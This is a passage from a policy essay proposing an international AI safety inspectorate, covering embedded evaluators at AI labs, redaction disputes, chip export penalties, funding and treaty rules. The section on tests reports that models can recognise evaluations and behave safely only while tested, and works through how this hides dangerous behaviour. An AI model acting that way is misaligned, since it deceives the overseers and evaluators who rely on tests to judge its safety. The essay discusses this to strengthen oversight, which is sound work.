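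Compute therefore works better as a guide to where inspectors should look than as a test of what is dangerous.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Judging which models are dangerous requires testing them, and the tests have become less reliable. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and argues that access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and training logs does not solve the problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of real cases, but detects four out of five tests and behaves safely in them. Testers would see a rate of 1% and pass the model if the limit were 2%.

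AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, a problem car regulators have also faced. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers had first noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an AI safety body would be to inspect records of what models do when they work inside the company that developed them, which is harder to stage than a test.

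The choice of test also matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that testing a model alone can miss what it does when other software lets it act as an agent. A weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. In aviation, ICAO's auditors could ask hundreds of standard questions because governments had already agreed on what a competent regulator does. An AI inspectorate set up now would have no such list. It could still collect facts that need less judgment, such as the three measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development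 inside frontier labs* proposes: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026 two American companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, which gives some idea of what inspectors could expect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

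| Arrangement | Size and length | What the evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Their findings, less redactions that Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Public reports, including the limits on their work |
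| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Their assessment of those tests |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. METR had the right to tell them so and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

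METR's access was still useful. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version METR read, Anthropic was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought its models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who saw only the published report could not have known how close that judgment was.

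OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to offer anything. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that the pilot might not produce a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo could say this publicly because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

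Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR's evaluators to resident bank examiners. Gyges argues that METR has about 35 employees, close social ties to AI companies and no power that Anthropic can't take away, whereas a bank can't opt out of its examiners. METR partly concedes the point about ties, having disclosed that some staff have friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of their employees. But METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is some evidence that it can be independent in practice. The argument about power is much stronger. Chemical inspectors' right of access achieved little in Syria because the host was unwilling, and METR's evaluators don't have even that right.

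An international body should be free to publish its conclusions, like METR, and to describe what it couldn't see, like Apollo. Neither the company nor its government should decide what counts as a secret. A small panel outside the company could settle disputed redactions, and member governments' representatives could read the full evidence under rules like those that protect chemical companies' trade secrets. Governments would need to trust the panel a good deal, since the information it allowed to be published might help a rival's laboratories.

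The inspectorate would also have to guard against theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an access key from it in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they took nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with records from every leading laboratory would attract more capable attackers, including the intelligence services of its own members. It would be safest for inspectors to work on site and take away only their conclusions, though this would make it harder to prove a finding later.

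### Chips and markets as penalties

The most effective penalties among the older bodies were lost trade and lost traffic, and the equivalent for AI is lost access to chips. Under Belfield's proposal, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and would have governments cap chip production and build limits into the chips to make forbidden training physically difficult.

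The United States controls exports of the leading chip designs, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. These governments could impose the penalty without a vote in the Security Council. They would lose sales, so the penalty would cost them more than a ban on unsafe airlines, but the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022 anyway. Ansari notes that exporters can't reliably tell who is using the chips after a sale. A country could therefore get around a ban by smuggling chips or renting computing power.

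A chip ban also works slowly, because it stops a country from adding to its stock but leaves it the chips it has. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a country with 29,000 chips could, a year into the ban, train a model that would have needed 174,000 chips when the ban began. The ban would penalize the country by making it fall behind its rivals, but would not stop it from reaching a given level of ability.

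The other source of leverage is market access, which more countries control. The EU could bar companies from selling models that inspectors had not examined, much as it bans unsafe airlines. This would work well against companies that depend on sales to the public, but it would do little about military laboratories or models that a company uses only for its own research.

Many governments would object that chip controls keep today's leading countries ahead. The United States would be policing a technology in which its own companies lead, and countries without chip factories would need its permission to catch up. The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty drew similar complaints. Chip controls also have a practical drawback, because a country that expects exporters to cut it off will build its own chip industry sooner. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate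 is already ending.

Designers can soften the objection by having inspectors visit American laboratories under the same rules as everyone else's. They could also guarantee any country that passes inspection the right to buy chips, and set up a fund to help poorer countries buy them. Parties to the ozone treaty made a similar bargain with China and India. Without one, chip controls would remain mostly a tool of American foreign policy.

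### Who would work there

An AI inspectorate would need fewer people than the atomic agency, since perhaps ten companies and their largest data centres would account for most of the work. But it would have to compete for staff with laboratories that pay experienced researchers several times what UN salary scales allow. Two hundred specialists at an average of $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year, less than the test-ban commission's budget. Governments could afford this, but it would be harder to persuade them to pay inspectors more than ministers.

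Borrowing staff is cheaper than hiring them, and companies and national AI institutes could lend people as governments lend auditors to ICAO. But an inspector who hopes to return to a laboratory may be reluctant to offend it. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods. An inspectorate could require both, but longer cooling-off periods would put off more applicants.

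Non-cash support also needs rules. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. A body with its own budget could buy the access it needs.

Where that budget comes from matters more than its size. A body can replace Japan, Britain and other mid-sized contributors, but dependence on one or two large ones led to José Bustani's removal from the chemical weapons organization and helped to close the Bureau for Informatics. A small levy on chip sales would spread the cost. If the world bought $200 billion of AI chips in a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million. The exporting governments would still have to collect the money and could stop, so a levy would make political pressure less convenient but would not remove it.

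### Quick complaints from more people

Governments rarely accuse one another formally, while unions and campaign groups readily brought complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. An AI body should therefore accept complaints from laboratory employees and embedded evaluators as well as governments, and its own staff should be able to open an inquiry. Rival companies would be tempted to use complaints to slow each other down, so someone would have to screen them. Screening should not require a committee's unanimous agreement, as it did under the labour declaration.

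An AI safety body would also have to settle disputes faster. Qatar waited two years and nine months to learn that ICAO's Council could hear its case. If efficiency improved sixfold a year over that period, a training run that needed 138 chips at the start would need one by the end, and a dispute about the run would be pointless. The body could adopt the rule used for chemical weapons challenge inspections and WTO panel rulings, which go ahead unless members vote to stop them. It could also keep decisions in force during appeals, which would give losing parties less reason to appeal just to gain time. A company might then halt work for months over a finding that later proved wrong, so compensation would be fair.

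### How many states, and how much notice

The United States and China would be enough to start an AI safety body, because their companies train most of the leading models. An agreement between them could slow those companies even if no other country joined. It would not be enough for long, because more countries will be able to reach a given ability as the compute it needs falls, and companies may move work to data centres outside the agreement. Members could respond by refusing to trade chips with countries that stay out, as the ozone treaty did with the substances it controlled.

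The treaty should take effect once any five states have ratified it, with the strictest limits beginning when the United States and China have both joined. Until then, the other members could set up inspections and train staff, much as the test-ban commission has done. The entry rule should not name a long list of countries, as the test ban's does. A threshold based on a share of the world total, like the ozone treaty's, would not suit compute, since a single country probably has more than half of it and could block any threshold above that.

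An AI safety body would need a separate arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but can't join a UN treaty. Taiwan might follow the rules without joining, as it has with the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Weapons treaties let states leave after about three months, roughly as long as the training run in the table. A state that gave three months' notice and used the time to prepare could have a forbidden model about six months after its announcement. With a year's notice, it would need about 15 months. The postal union reached its compromise in 11 months, so a year seems about right for reassuring partners or making a new deal. Governments would resist being bound for that long if a rival cheated, so a member should be able to suspend a limit, without leaving the treaty, as soon as inspectors confirm that another member has breached it.

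A departing state should also have to return imported chips or keep them under inspection. This rule would work better for chips than it would have for North Korea's home-built reactor, because few countries can make advanced chips.

### Four blueprints

| Blueprint | What it would do | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI | Inspect laboratories and data centres directly | Atomic and chemical inspectors | No settled tests, and slow to build |
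| Certification of countries' rules | Audit governments, and restrict chips or sales for those that fail | ICAO's audits with American and European restrictions | Little hold over the countries that make the chips |
| A US-China agreement | Limit the two leaders, each checking the other | Soviet-American missile treaties | Either can end it, and others remain outside |
| A framework convention | Agree principles now and limits later | The ozone and climate conventions | May never reach limits |

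Belfield proposes building an IAEA for AI gradually out of the existing network of AI institutes. The body would first agree on tests, then monitor countries' compliance, and only later try out inspections of data centres. This is the natural order, but Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades to build. The IAEA took 40 years to get from its founding to the Additional Protocol.

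Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together. Like Baruch's plan for a single owner of all dangerous nuclear plants, this would make checking simpler. But unlike Baruch's plan, which invited the Soviet Union to join from the start, the project would not admit China until later, which would give China a reason to build faster.

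Certification has the best record of the four, because aviation's version changed what governments did and individual regulators could impose the penalty themselves. It suits countries that import their chips and whose companies want to sell abroad. It has little influence over the United States, and less over China each year as its chip industry grows. A US-China agreement would cover those two countries, but without laboratory access it would rest on trust. The two blueprints could therefore be combined, with an agreement between the leaders and certification for everyone else. A framework convention could add legitimacy, as long as it didn't delay the other two.

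### The case against building one

The strongest case against any AI body starts with the falling chip numbers in the table. If the compute needed for a dangerous model drops sixfold a year, inspectors will be watching the largest data centres while dangerous models can be trained in places they can't watch. Their clean reports could then do harm, as they may have done in Iraq before 1991. The body would use up political effort that governments might have put into national laws, which can take effect sooner and be enforced by courts and police. It might also give a few exporting governments lasting control over a technology that everyone needs.

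No arrangement described here could keep a given AI capability out of a determined state's reach for more than a few years, so a treaty that promised to do so would be symbolic, however many inspectors it had.

The argument is weaker against the more modest aim of gaining a few years of warning, which would be worth having if governments used them to strengthen their defences. The newest and most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs, which are still hard to hide. National laws alone can't provide this warning. If the United States or China slows its own companies, it needs some assurance that the other is doing the same. Inspectors exist to give that assurance, and inspection was the part of the nuclear system that worked best in Iran until 2025.

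Inspections could still give false comfort. The best protection is for inspectors to report what they could not see as prominently as what they found.

### Features in order of priority

The features that matter most for AI come first. "Well supported" means that at least two of the older bodies give good evidence for the feature, though none of them tested it on AI.

1. Compulsory access for inspectors, on the same terms for every member. Well supported by the atomic and chemical inspectors and by ICAO's audits.
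2. Penalties that national regulators or customs officers can impose themselves, such as refusing chips or market access. Well supported by the ozone treaty, aviation and the tanker rules.
3. An entry rule that no outsider can block. Well supported by the contrast between the chemical weapons treaty and the test ban.
4. Evidence that the inspected government doesn't control, from employees, satellites or outside scientists. Well supported by the CFC-11 discovery and by the exposure of the Soviet and Iranian programmes.
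5. Limits that tighten by default, without new ratification. Weakly supported, because only the ozone treaty comes close and its limits never had to change every month.
6. A right for evaluators to publish conclusions and to say what they could not see. Weakly supported, by a few months' experience at two companies.
7. Independent funding, with pay high enough to attract specialists. Weakly supported, since the links between staff, autonomy and performance may run the other way.
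8. Complaints from employees and evaluators, with short deadlines. Weakly supported, mainly by the OECD guidelines.
9. A year's notice before leaving. Weakly supported, by one dispute over postal fees.
10. A formal tribunal for disputes between states. Weakly supported outside trade, and the feature an AI body could most easily do without at first.
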